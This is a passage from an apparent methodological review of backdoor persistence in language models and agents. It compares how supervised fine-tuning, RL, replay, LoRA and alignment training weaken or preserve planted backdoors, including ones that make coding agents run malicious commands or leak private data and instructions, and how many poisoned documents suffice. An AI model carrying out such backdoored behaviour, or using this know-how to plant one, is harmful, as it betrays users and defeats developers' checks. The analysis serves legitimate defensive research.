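SFT caused nearly all of the drop in ASR. During RL, no ASR in the table moved by more than two percentage points, which chance could easily explain with 100 inputs. For the original backdoor, a developer who measured persistence from release to deployment would report ratios of 7%, 20% and 8%, while one who downloaded the model after SFT and applied only RL would report about 100%.

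The amount of RL in the 150 steps also differed between agents. The smallest agent worked on 8 tasks per step and the others on 32, so the smallest attempted a quarter as many tasks in total.

### The same recipe with different data

The team's earlier version of the experiment used the same SFT and RL settings, but the data sets for planting the backdoor, SFT and testing could overlap. After SFT, the original backdoor's ASR was 40% in the 7-billion-parameter agent, compared with 20% in the later experiment, and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter agent, compared with 8%. The ranking of the two agents also reversed. With the trigger at the first possible position, the larger agent's ASR was 51% in the earlier experiment and 2% in the later one.

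The planting set and the developer's SFT set had only two complete records in common, so the gap probably doesn't come from the developer reinforcing the backdoor by training on the attacker's exact records. The test set shared one record with the planting set and none with the SFT set. A larger overlap, of 470 records, involved data that the attacker used only for the strengthened backdoor. These counts cover only exact copies, so different records of the same task could still have contributed to the gap. The planting sets also differed slightly in size, and two training runs can differ by chance. The cause of the gap is therefore unknown, but the gap is far too large to come from the choice of 100 test inputs alone. Someone who repeats the recipe with other data from the same source could get a result that differs from a single post-SFT figure for one of these agents by a factor of two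 to six.

RL also looked less neutral in the earlier experiment, where it raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's ASR from 51% to 70% with the trigger at the first position. If both tests used the same 100 inputs, this rise is unlikely to be test noise. Even in the least favourable case, where RL removed the backdoor's effect on 30 inputs and created it on 49, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.03. A single run cannot show whether RL would produce the same rise again.

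The number of updates also doesn't show how much of the data was new. In the continuation runs described earlier, more SFT on the original records left the ASR at 16%, while SFT on new records brought it down to 2%. By the time the ASR had settled at 16% to 17%, the agent had seen each original record about ten times. In the 3,100 updates on new data, it saw 4,871 new records about five times each. The runs also differed in length and in the kind of record. Zhan and colleagues did not check whether the agent still worked well afterwards.

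### When the user rehearses the old task

Developers who teach a model something new often want it to keep its old skills. One way to do this is replay, which mixes some examples of the old task into the new training data. Cui and colleagues tested how replay affects P-Trojan, their attack on film-review classifiers. After the cleanup round, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic and programming, with and without replay. They also tried FREEZE, which keeps part of the model's weights fixed.

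| Training on the new tasks | ASR on film reviews | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on arithmetic | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67% | 80.8% | 46% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 41% | 46.2% |
| FREEZE | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

The replay data consisted of 2,000 clean film reviews, slightly more than a quarter of the examples in that round. Although the reviews contained no trigger, the ASR was 33 points higher when they were included. The model also kept more of its skill at classifying reviews than it did without replay. This fits the gradient account, because P-Trojan's trigger is optimised so that training on film reviews also supports the backdoor.

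The 100% persistence reported for P-Trojan in this model comes from the run with replay. The backdoor started at 100%, so the ratio without replay is 67%. A company that adds arithmetic to a working review classifier would probably use replay, so the higher figure describes its risk. The lower figure is more relevant to a company that only wants an arithmetic tutor, since it has no reason to include film reviews. The reported figure for LLaMA3.2-1B also comes from a run with replay, and Cui and colleagues report no run without it for that model.

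Replay does not protect every backdoor, and some survive without it. In LLaMA3.2-1B, the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNet-CE fell from 77% to 29% despite replay, while P-Trojan kept an ASR of 99% in the smallest model without replay. The order of the two rounds mattered little for P-Trojan in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the final ASR was 98% when the cleanup round came last.

The backdoor fully survived fine-tuning with FREEZE, but the model scored only 9.8% on programming, compared with about 46% for the other methods. Survival is less impressive when the training fails to teach something the user wanted. A persistence test should therefore report performance on the new task as well as the ASR.

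P-Trojan also did less well when Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their 7-billion-parameter coding agent. In the experiment with overlapping data, its ASR after SFT was 52%, compared with 40% for an ordinary trigger and 80% for their own strengthened backdoor. Combining P-Trojan with the strengthened backdoor gave 100%. The 52% doesn't refute Cui and colleagues' original result, because the model, task and training were all different, but it does show that the attack's "over 99% persistence" doesn't hold in every setting.

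### Studies that seem to disagree

Research on safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave well, has produced results that look contradictory. In the best-known early study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in Claude models, including one that made a model insert security flaws into code, and found that the backdoors could survive safety training. Souly and colleagues report that survival was more likely in larger models and in models trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad, and that SFT was the most effective removal method.

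Later studies planted the backdoor during pretraining, changed the target behaviour or tested agents. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models from scratch and then applied SFT and DPO. Souly and colleagues ran what they call simulated alignment on models that switched from English to German when a trigger appeared. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that leak a user's private information when a trigger appears on a web page or in a tool's output.

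| Study | Model size (parameters) | Target behaviour | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Several sizes | Security flaws in code | Safety training, including RL | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion | Gibberish (denial of service) | SFT, then DPO | Up to 100% of replies |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion | Compliance with harmful requests (jailbreaking) | SFT, then DPO | No consistent effect on safety |
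| Souly and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Switch to German | SFT on German questions answered in English | ASR near 0% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | 3 to 8 billion | Leak of private information | RL that rewards task success | Survived |

Model size cannot explain the pattern. Zhang and colleagues saw backdoors both survive and disappear in models of the same sizes. The 6.9-billion-parameter model that lost its backdoor in Souly and colleagues' test was about as large as models that kept theirs elsewhere. Size may still matter within one setting. Among Hu and colleagues' command-line agents, larger models had a higher ASR at the end of training, but Zhan and colleagues found no such trend among their three coding agents.

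The target behaviour explains more than the kind of fine-tuning does. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the gibberish and jailbreaking backdoors had the same pretraining budget and later training, so the difference must come from the behaviours themselves or from how the training affects them. They suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. The trigger still had an effect, since the models' replies often broke down into nonsense when it was present, but a classifier for unsafe content does not count nonsense as a success. Part of the apparent difference in survival may therefore come from how success was measured in each test.

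Souly and colleagues point out another difficulty with planting a jailbreak during pretraining. Before safety training, a model continues harmful text with or without a trigger, so the poisoned documents do little to teach it to connect compliance with the trigger. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse, and in Zhang and colleagues' case it drew on the same collection of harmful requests as the poison. An ordinary pretrained model does not produce gibberish, however, so a trigger for gibberish makes a clear difference from the start.

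That explanation must be incomplete, though. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already refused harmful requests without the trigger, yet the jailbreaking backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in it did not survive their long run of clean fine-tuning.

### Training that contradicts the backdoor

Simulated alignment differs from ordinary clean fine-tuning because it trains the model directly against the target behaviour. The backdoor makes a model answer in German, and the training data pair German questions with English answers. Souly and colleagues chose this as a stand-in for safety training, which pairs harmful requests with harmless answers.

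Alignment fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in both models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo had learned the backdoor from 90 or 180 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 10,000. About 100 alignment examples were enough to lower its attack success rate below 30%, though not to zero. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had learned the backdoor during continued pretraining. After 2,000 alignment examples, its attack success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not it had first been trained on general instruction examples (up to 52,000).

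One hundred examples is very few compared with the roughly 24,000 that the coding agents processed during SFT. The models and backdoors were too different for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that the content of the data can matter more than the amount. Some of the fall could be ordinary forgetting. A control group trained on 100 English questions with English answers would show how much of the fall came from contradicting the target behaviour.

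The same explanation fits Hu and colleagues' results with command-line agents. Their SFT and DPO data included safe answers from the collection that Zhang and colleagues had used, yet the backdoor remained strong in the largest model. Learning to refuse harmful requests does not teach an agent that a particular installation command is dangerous. "Survived safety training" can therefore mean that a backdoor persisted despite training against the behavior it triggers, or that the training never addressed that behavior.

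### SFT, preference training and RL

Zhan and colleagues' table suggests that SFT weakens backdoors and RL preserves them. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert and colleagues report that RL with GRPO improved their agents' performance on ordinary tasks without removing the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues describe the ASR in those experiments as essentially unchanged. In *Sleeper Agents*, a backdoor for inserting code flaws also survived RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. One version inserted slightly more flaws afterwards, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might reflect noise or a better grasp of coding.

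The first half has clear exceptions. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned the written reasoning in a training set so that a model would, for example, recommend a fictional textbook whenever someone asked for chemistry resources. The trigger is a topic rather than a fixed string. In one test, more SFT on clean data changed the ASR from 81% to 80%. In another, DPO lowered it from 60% to 56% after one pass through the data and 51% after two. But the model's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 63.8% to 51.2% over the same two passes, so DPO may have damaged the model generally. The nine-point fall in ASR could also be chance, since there were only 100 test questions.

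RL and SFT in these experiments also differ in far more than the training method. The clearest example is the learning rate. Zhan and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT and at most $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for RL, a hundredth as much. Their RL run used a version of Adam, an optimiser that typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate in one update. If SFT behaves similarly and each RL step is one update, adding up the learning rates gives a rough ceiling on how far a weight can move:

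$$\text{SFT: } 3{,}000 \times 5 \times 10^{-5} = 0.15, \qquad \text{RL: } 150 \times 5 \times 10^{-7} = 0.000075 .$$

The upper limit on how far the weights can move is 2,000 times higher for SFT than for RL. Actual movement is smaller in both cases because successive updates partly cancel out, but the gap is so large that the experiment can't separate the effect of RL from the effect of barely moving the weights. A simple control would be to run SFT for 150 updates at the RL learning rate. If the attack success rate (ASR) also didn't change, the small updates would be enough to explain why RL preserved the backdoor.

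Small updates can still distort a measurement. The rise from 51% to 70% in the earlier data split happened at the low RL learning rate. If many test inputs are close to the point where the agent switches between the normal and malicious commands, a slight change in the weights can move them to either side of it.

Souly and colleagues found that lower learning rates require more poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. Their learning-rate tests did not cover removal, though it would be reasonable to expect that lower rates also require more clean examples to remove one. A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one released model at several learning rates and compare their ASRs both after the same number of updates and after they had learned the new task equally well. Comparing only after equal updates would make backdoors look more persistent at the lowest rates, because a model that has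 learned almost nothing new is also less likely to have lost its backdoor.

### Full and low-rank updates

Many users can't afford to retrain every weight of a large model. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the corrected matrix is

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. (Implementations usually multiply $BA$ by a constant as well.) With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or 0.8%.

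Restricting the update does not guarantee that a backdoor survives, at least when the training data oppose the target behaviour. Souly and colleagues used LoRA for Pythia's general instruction training, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and kept the same optimiser and learning rate for the 250 alignment updates that followed. The ASR still fell almost to zero. The FREEZE result suggests that backdoors may survive LoRA more easily, although FREEZE restricts training differently. One reason to expect this is that LoRA keeps all the original weights and its correction can change the model in only a limited number of ways.

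None of these experiments fine-tuned the same backdoored model on the same data with both LoRA and full updates, so they don't show which method removes more of the backdoor. Such a comparison would need to account for the learning rate, because users often choose a higher rate for LoRA than for full training, and that could cause a difference in survival.

LoRA can also matter at the planting stage. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service used a method like LoRA when they planted the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, which would have confined the backdoor to relatively few weights and might have made it easier to remove. Zhan and colleagues' results are evidence against a general rule that backdoors trained with LoRA are easier to remove. They strengthened their backdoor with a rank-16 LoRA correction and merged it into the model before release, which raised the ASR after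 SFT from 20% to 74% in the 7-billion-parameter agent. However, full training had already planted that backdoor, so their experiment doesn't test one planted with LoRA alone.

### What a persistence figure must state

Readers can interpret a persistence figure only if they know what the model went through between the two tests. The experiments above suggest a minimum set of details:

- **The data.** The number of different examples matters as well as the number of passes, and so does any overlap with the attacker's data. Researchers should say whether the data include the task to which the backdoor is attached, as replay does, and whether they contradict the target behaviour.
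- **The stages and their order.** A ratio for RL alone and a ratio for SFT followed by RL can differ by a factor of ten or more, as they do in two of the three coding agents.
- **The amount of training.** This means the learning rate and its schedule, the optimiser, the batch size and the number of updates. Giving all of them also exposes mistakes. Souly and colleagues describe one clean run as 100,000 examples and 32,000 steps, but at their stated batch size of 32 it would take only about 3,100 steps.
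- **The weights that changed.** For LoRA, this includes the rank and the parts of the model that received a correction. For partial freezing, it means the parts that stayed fixed.
- **What the model learned.** A score on the new task, before and after, shows whether the training did what a real user would want.
- **The number of training runs.** Repeating the test on more prompts does not show how much the result would vary if someone trained the model again.

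One could report the result for the original backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter coding agent as follows. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 20% on 100 new inputs after one supervised fine-tuning run. The run used 5,000 successful bug fixes that shared no tasks with the data used to plant the backdoor. It made 3,000 updates, with eight records per update and a constant learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The share of benchmark bugs that the agent fixed rose from 4.3% to 6.7%.

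## What does clean accuracy show, and against what should it be compared?

Clean accuracy is a model's performance on inputs without the trigger, such as the share of bugs that a coding agent fixes. Researchers report it at release to help show whether the backdoor is hidden, since a model that does its ordinary job badly is likely to be inspected. They report it again after clean fine-tuning to help show whether a low ASR could simply be the result of damage to the model. For example, if a backdoor is meant to make a film-review classifier label reviews positive, a damaged classifier that labels every review negative has an ASR of zero, but that score doesn't show that fine-tuning removed the backdoor.

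A good test of clean accuracy uses prompts that could elicit the backdoor behavior even without the trigger. Khilar asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The trigger made the models agree with the suggestion, but without the trigger they answered about 88% of questions correctly. The clean questions also contained wrong suggestions, so a model that had come to agree with users in general would have scored lower.

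High clean accuracy is weak evidence that a model is safe. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) fine-tuned language models with and without a backdoor in the same way on data from Amazon and Twitter. Their accuracy afterwards was about the same, so a user could not have used it to tell which model had the backdoor.

### Three baselines

An accuracy of 75% may be a loss or a gain, depending on the model it is compared with. There are three common choices.

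| Baseline | What the difference measures | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before the attacker planted anything | The combined effect of planting and fine-tuning | Which of the two caused a loss |
| Released model | The effect of fine-tuning | Damage from planting |
| Reference model, with no backdoor and the same fine-tuning | The cost of the backdoor that remains at the end | Damage that fine-tuning does to both models |

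The choice of comparison matters a lot for Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter coding agent, which they tested on the 300 software bugs in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark.

| State of the agent | Bugs fixed, original backdoor | Bugs fixed, strengthened backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 101 | 101 |
| At release | 20 | 16 |
| After SFT | 16 | 17 |
| After RL | 14 | 16 |

The two backdoored versions never differ by more than four bugs, so strengthening the backdoor seems to have done little harm to performance. Fine-tuning also did little harm, compared with the released model. Neither comparison shows that planting the original backdoor had already cut the number of bugs the agent could fix from 101 to 20. Zhan and colleagues report this loss and limit their claim of comparable performance to the two backdoored versions. Even that claim is weaker than it looks, because an agent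 that fixes about 5% of bugs can't get much worse. If we treat the final scores of 14 and 16 bugs as independent, the data are compatible with a gap of about four percentage points, which is nearly as large as the scores.

It is not clear why the agent lost so much. False triggering is an unlikely cause, since the agent never issued the malicious command on 100 inputs without the trigger at any test during RL. The planting data might have caused the loss even without a backdoor. They paired each triggered example with a normal response to the same situation without the trigger, so an easy control would be to train the original model on only the normal examples and count the bugs it fixes.

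A second control would be the original model after the developer's SFT and RL, which Zhan and colleagues do not report. If that model fixed about 100 bugs, a developer who knew what to expect would notice that something was wrong with the backdoored agent. If it fixed about 15, the developer's training would be enough to explain the backdoored agent's poor result, and the backdoor would be well hidden.

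The 7-billion-parameter agent, by contrast, looked better than the original model once it was backdoored. It fixed none of the 300 bugs before planting, 4.3% at release and 9.0% after RL. Planting the backdoor seems to have taught it something about working as an agent.

Comparing against a reference model can also mislead. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and fine-tuned a reference model on 1,000 clean examples. They gave each model 100 questions from several benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the original model scored 95%, the poisoned model 75% and the reference model 50%. The poisoned model therefore scored 20 points lower than the original model but 25 points higher than the reference model. The results on a harder set of science questions were similar, at 84%, 54% and 41%.

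Some of these losses have to do with the form of the answers. The fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions, and the models often explained an answer without naming its letter. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model did better than the reference model because its training data were more varied. A closer reference model would have been trained on the same requests with normal answers, so that the two models differed only in the backdoor.

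The poisoned model in this test had a "clean accuracy" of 100%, despite losing 20 points on ARC-Easy. Souly and colleagues use the term for the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model does not show the target behaviour (100% minus the FTR), so it does not measure general ability.

### Accuracy on which task?

After fine-tuning, a model can be tested on the task the attacker attached the backdoor to, the task the user just taught it, and general benchmarks. A good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the others.

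The news-sorting test in *MetaBackdoor* is the second kind. The backdoor, which makes the model leak its confidential instructions when the input is long enough, came from poisoned programming data. After fine-tuning, the backdoored model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that started the same fine-tuning without a backdoor. This is the right comparison for a user who only wants to sort news.

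The two scores don't show why the ASR fell to 40%. Fine-tuning may have weakened the link between the trigger and the leak, or it may have made the model worse at copying long text by teaching it to answer with a single label. Asking the fine-tuned model to repeat harmless text from its prompt would help distinguish these explanations. Its programming score would also help, but *MetaBackdoor* doesn't report it.

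The measured loss of clean accuracy from planting a backdoor also depends on the task, so testing on only one task can understate it. In the same study's tests of backdoored classifiers, planting lowered accuracy by less than 0.7 percentage points on news articles but by about 5.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

General benchmarks matter most when someone fine-tunes a model to remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports tests of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP correctly classified 65.6% of the pictures in CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, before a simple backdoor was planted and 63.8% afterwards. Three cleaning methods that fine-tune on clean data reduced this to 52.4%, 48.4% and 40.8%, so cleaning lowered accuracy far more than the backdoor had. A defender who checked only the images used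 for cleaning could miss this loss.

Accuracy can also recover while the backdoor stays. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack on a small image network that lowered its clean accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 80.2% without the backdoor. One pass of fine-tuning on about 500 clean images raised it to 79.1%, but the ASR stayed above 99% through all 20 passes. Judged by accuracy alone, the fine-tuning would have seemed to be repairing the network, and the paper warns of a "false sense of security". This kind of backdoor does not always survive, however. In a different network, its ASR fell from 93.5% to 40.3%.

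### When forgetting looks like removal

A backdoor attached to a task may depend on the model's ability to do that task. If fine-tuning on arithmetic makes a classifier lose its ability to classify film reviews, it may also stop responding to a trigger inside one. The ASR then falls even though the training did not act on the backdoor specifically. This may have happened with P-Trojan, an attack by Cui and colleagues. The ASR and the model's accuracy on film reviews were both lower when the new training left out the old reviews.

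Researchers can check how the model classifies triggered inputs after fine-tuning. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls accuracy on these inputs robust accuracy. ASR and robust accuracy cannot add up to more than 100%, and the remainder is the share of triggered inputs that get some other wrong answer.

Suppose that fine-tuning lowers the ASR of two traffic-sign networks from 100% to 20%, but the first now recognises 75% of signs with the trigger and the second only 15%. Most of the backdoor is gone from the first network, while the second gives 65% of triggered signs a wrong label that the attacker did not choose. Clean accuracy helps to explain these errors. If the second network also fails on ordinary signs, the training damaged it. If it does well on them, the trigger still disrupts it but usually no longer causes the error the attacker wanted. With only two possible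 labels, as in the film-review classifier, robust accuracy (the share of triggered inputs labelled correctly) is always 100% minus the ASR, so it adds no information.

Robust accuracy should also be compared with clean accuracy, not with 100%, so that ordinary mistakes aren't counted against the defence. Wu and colleagues treat the share of other wrong answers as a sign of how well a defence restores correct behaviour. They found that this share was smallest on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200, and they explain that the right label is harder to recover among more candidates. But their network without a backdoor scored 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and only 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet, so even a perfect repair would leave about 6% of answers wrong on the first and 42% on the second.

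### Clean accuracy at release and later survival

Clean accuracy may also help predict which backdoors survive. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), an image network learned its backdoor much faster than its ordinary task, and its ASR passed 90% while clean accuracy was still near 20%. The researchers saved versions of the network at different levels of clean accuracy and fine-tuned them on clean data. Versions with higher clean accuracy before fine-tuning tended to have a higher ASR afterward. The correlation was 0.54, so initial clean accuracy accounted for about 29% of the variation in final ASR.

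Their explanation is that a network that learns the clean task and the backdoor together uses the same internal features for both, so clean training cannot easily overwrite the backdoor. This is plausible, but the more accurate versions had presumably also trained on the poisoned images for longer, so their backdoors may have been stronger in a way that an ASR above 90% can't show. Either way, if two attacks differ in clean accuracy at release, a difference in persistence may not be due to the attack methods themselves.

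Zhan and colleagues saw a similar, extreme case. Two experimental versions of their 7-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command on 87% and 99% of inputs without the trigger. Both reached an ASR of zero within the first pass of clean SFT. Clean SFT trains directly against such misbehavior because its examples are inputs without the trigger. In both versions, the gradients of the clean task also worked against the backdoor, so the experiment cannot show how much each factor contributed.

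### Near-trigger accuracy

A backdoor can stay inactive on ordinary inputs and still respond to the wrong trigger. Near-trigger accuracy (NTA) measures how often the model behaves normally on inputs with a similar but wrong trigger. The FTR mostly misses this problem because ordinary inputs rarely contain anything like the trigger. Souly and colleagues' poisoned Llama model never complied with a harmful request that had no trigger, but its NTA was 93%, so it complied with 7% of those that had a similar, wrong trigger. A defender who guesses at triggers has a better chance of finding a backdoor that responds to similar ones. NTA also matters for persistence, because clean training can make a surviving backdoor harder to find. In the Pythia test described earlier, clean training brought the NTA back to nearly 100% while the backdoor still worked on many inputs.

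NTA depends heavily on how close the wrong trigger is to the real one. The length trigger in *MetaBackdoor* was meant to work only on inputs of 64 tokens or more, but the model also leaked its instructions on 55% of inputs with 63 tokens and 15% of those with 60, giving NTAs of 45% and 85%. A test with much shorter inputs would probably have found almost no leaks. An NTA is therefore hard to interpret unless the study lists the near-triggers it used.

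*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) uses a stricter test for a sentiment classifier whose trigger is a single symbol in a fixed place. The controls are reviews without the symbol and four kinds of near-trigger, such as the symbol in the body of the review or two symbols in a row. For each near-trigger and each class of review, the researchers calculate how much the error rate rose when the attacker edited the model. They then report the largest rise, or zero if there was none:

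$$W = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{c,\,y}\ \Delta e_{c,y}\Big),$$

where $c$ is the near-trigger, $y$ is the true class and $\Delta e_{c,y}$ is the change in the error rate.

Separating the classes matters because overall accuracy can hide a shift towards the attacker's label. Suppose the attacker wants the label "negative" and the test set has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. If the edited model labels 8 more positive reviews as negative but also corrects 8 mistakes on negative ones, its accuracy is unchanged, even though the rate at which it calls positive reviews negative has risen by 8 percentage points. This can also happen on reviews without a trigger, so it makes sense to report clean accuracy by class too.

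Because $W$ is the largest of eight differences, it is likely to be positive by chance when there are few test reviews, even if the edit had no effect on near-triggers. Computing $W$ for two models without a backdoor would give a reference value that shows how large it gets from noise alone. Near-trigger accuracy also has to be read together with the ASR, since it will be 100% for a model that has lost its backdoor completely.

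### Combining ASR and accuracy in one score

Many studies of defences combine the fall in ASR and the fall in clean accuracy into one number. The most common is the defence effectiveness rating (DER) from *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. It adds 1 to the fall in ASR, subtracts the fall in clean accuracy and halves the result. Wu and colleagues adopted the formula unchanged.

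The 2023 paper reports two results that have almost the same score but mean quite different things. Both are for an attack on CIFAR-10 whose trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.01% | 99.06% | – |
| Fine-pruning | 92.05% | 21.32% | 88.39% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 71.68% | 0.86% | 88.44% |

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the network. It lowered the ASR by 77.74 percentage points and clean accuracy by 0.96, so its rating is $(0.7774 - 0.0096 + 1)/2$, or 88.39%. The network still works well, but the attack succeeds on a fifth of triggered images. Anti-backdoor learning, which trains a new network on the poisoned data, left almost nothing of the backdoor, but the new network misclassifies 28% of clean images, up from 7%. An owner worried about attackers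 would choose anti-backdoor learning, while one worried about ordinary mistakes would choose fine-pruning, and the rating doesn't help either of them decide.

The formula gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of accuracy, which produces odd results when accuracy was low to begin with. On Tiny ImageNet, the same attack produced a network with 55.21% clean accuracy and 98.51% ASR. Replacing that network with a program that gives every image the same label, other than the attacker's target, would reduce accuracy to 0.5% and ASR to zero, for a rating of 71.9%. Seven of the nine defences in the paper's own comparison scored lower, including ordinary fine-tuning at 51.85%.

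The highest possible rating also depends on $A_0$, the ASR before the defence. It is $(1 + A_0)/2$, so a defence against a backdoor with an initial ASR of 74.42% can score at most 87.2%. In the 2023 paper, the proposed defence reduced the ASR of such a backdoor to 1.03% with almost no loss of accuracy and scored 86.69%. That outcome is better than either result in the table, but its rating is lower. Averages over several attacks combine ratings that have different maximums.

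Wu and colleagues propose a second score, the robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy. A defence then gets credit only for triggered inputs that the model classifies correctly. The program with one label would score about 23%, well below the 50% that a defence would score by doing nothing.

Neither score solves the baseline problem, because both use the released model as the baseline. After SFT, the 30-billion-parameter coding agent's ASR fell from 100% to 7%, and the number of bugs it fixed fell from 20 to 16. Its DER is 95.8%, but would be 82.3% if measured against the 101 bugs that the original model could fix. Even 82.3% seems too high for an agent that has lost more than four fifths of its ability to fix bugs.

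## How should methods with different poisoning budgets be compared?

If one backdoor outlasts another under the same clean fine-tuning, the reason may be a better method or more poisoned data. To tell which, researchers have to hold the poisoning budget fixed or vary it deliberately. But "budget" has several meanings, and attacks with the same budget under one definition can have very different budgets under another.

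### What counts as the budget

The simplest measure of a poisoning budget is the number of poisoned examples, such as film reviews with the trigger "cf" and a false label. Dividing that number by the size of the training set gives what is often called the poisoning rate. In pretraining, documents vary so much in length that tokens can be the better unit. The smallest budget Hu and colleagues tried for their command-line agents was 2,500 documents, while the best-known attack by Souly and colleagues used 250. But the documents averaged about 200 tokens in Hu and colleagues' study and 1,680 in Souly and colleagues', so the budgets come to roughly 500,000 and 420,000 tokens.

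It also matters whether the examples are all different. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned data that developers might use to raise a model's benchmark scores. In one test, they poisoned 200 of 20,000 multiple-choice questions. The ASR was 56% when the 200 were four identical copies of each of 50 questions, and over 92% when they were four paraphrases of each. Training passed through the data twice, so the "number of poisoned examples" could be given as 50, 200 or 400.

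Paraphrasing did not help in a second task, where the trigger was any text about AI. With 200 poisoned examples derived from 50 texts, the ASR stayed below 8%, while 100 distinct texts raised it to at least 99%. This is probably because 50 texts cover too little of the topic. Each figure comes from a single training run.

When comparing methods, it is also easy to overlook how many training steps include any poison, which depends on how the poisoned examples are spread over the batches. Another easily overlooked difference is the attacker's access. Some attackers can only add text to somebody else's data, some run the whole training themselves, and some change the weights directly.

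| Experiment | Poisoned material | Share of the training data | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, smallest model | 250 documents | 0.0035% of tokens | Some of the pretraining text |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens | Some of the pretraining text |
| Hu and colleagues, smallest budget | 2,500 documents | 0.0005% of tokens | Some of the pretraining text |
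| Cui and colleagues, poisoning attacks | 2,000 film reviews | 40% of examples | The whole training run |
| Li and colleagues, BadEdit | 15 prompts | No training set | The weights |

### Count against share

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, which implies that larger models need more poisoned documents because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest on half and on double that amount of text. They trained each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

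The trigger was supposed to make the models write gibberish, so the researchers measured success by perplexity rather than ASR. They had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the writing had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, perplexity had risen by more than 200 at the end of training for every model size.

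The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion, yet the effect was similar. An experimenter who matched the percentage would have given the largest model about 5,400 documents, and might then have wrongly concluded that large models are easier to poison because the largest model had received more poisoned documents.

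The same study found this pattern with a true ASR. In the Pythia experiments, the trigger made the model switch to German. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar ASRs. The amount of earlier clean training also made little difference. With the learning rate held constant, the model learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches, whether poisoning began 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches into pretraining.

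Fine-tuning gave similar results. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ASR of a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo behaved the same way with that backdoor and with the one that makes the model switch to German. The ASR of the German backdoor passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

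Souly and colleagues summarise the German results with a fitted curve for $k$ poisoned examples in a training set of $n$:

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}} .$$

Solving it for an ASR of 80% gives

$$k = \frac{\ln\big(\ln(n/2)/\ln 1.25\big)}{\ln(1/0.9)} .$$

As $n$ rises from 1,000 to 100,000, $k$ rises by only about 17%, which is what "near-constant" means in the study's title. The formula is useful for this trend but not for estimating the value of $k$, because it gives 32 to 37, which is below the observed range. Rounding in the constants may explain the discrepancy. An automated search produced the formula, and the researchers caution that many other formulas could fit the same data.

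The poison count in the Llama experiments is harder to interpret because, for every harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer, the data also contained a harmful request without the trigger and a refusal. Adding more poison therefore also added more examples of when *not* to comply.

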